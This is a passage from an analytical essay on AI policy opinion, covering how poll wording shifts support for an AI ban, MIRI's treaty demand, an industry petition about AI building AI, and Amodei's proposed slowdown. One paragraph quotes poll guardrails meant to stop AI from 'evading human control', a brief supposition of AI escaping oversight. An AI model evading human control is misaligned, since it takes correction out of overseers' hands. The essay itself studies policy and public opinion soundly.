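The alternative offered explains much of the difference in support for a ban in this table. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over standards. So most of the ban's supporters in the second question chose it as a way to reject having no regulation. A campaigner could use the table to claim that the public overwhelmingly supports a ban or that it overwhelmingly rejects one.

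The same happened with data centres. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was one with safeguards.

Using the word "ban" in a question probably affects the answers too. The 82% agreed to a condition that amounts to a ban until a company can meet it, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe none can now. Most of those respondents presumably didn't think of it as a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want to wait for proof of safety and people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

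The 66% to 21% result is less damaging to MIRI than it looks, because the poll described the standards as guardrails that would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI from "evading human control". If governments could guarantee that, hardly anyone would need a ban. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to do it, a possibility the question didn't mention. A pollster could test how much this matters by telling half the respondents that experts disagree about whether such guardrails would work.

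### Did the extreme demand help milder ones?

Many more people in the AI industry now support slowing down than in 2023. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition released on 28 July 2026 about automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*.

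In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is much closer to the 2023 pause letter than to the *Time* essay.

Yudkowsky's demand may have made such proposals look moderate, just as radical protest groups made moderate groups look more moderate in the experiments described earlier. MIRI hoped for a similar effect when it wrote that discussion of its measures would help even if they weren't popular. But MIRI would count a 90-day wait as a success only if a halt followed.

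The fact that the July letter followed the book doesn't show that the book caused it. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and the people who signed the letter saw this in their own work. Their letter was about AI that builds AI, which suggests that this experience may have mattered more than a book. Many industry leaders had already signed the extinction statement in May 2023, more than two years before the book came out.

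MIRI's demand for a treaty may make Amodei's November plan look less drastic, but it has not protected the plan from attack. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour itself, and the contrast with MIRI's treaty does not rebut that charge.

An experiment could test whether hearing about a worldwide AI halt enforced by airstrikes makes voters more likely to support a 90-day wait. A pollster would ask a random half of voters about the halt and then the wait, and the other half about the wait alone. Support for the wait should be higher in the first half if the halt makes it seem reasonable by contrast, and lower if people lump the two together. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would take about 1,400 people in each half.

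That wouldn't explain what happened inside the companies. Researchers could interview people who signed the July letter about when and why they changed their minds, and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time. If MIRI's campaign mattered, some of them should have changed their minds soon after reading the essay or the book, or have used its demands in arguments with colleagues. If most changed their minds only when AI systems began doing their own jobs, the campaign probably had little effect.
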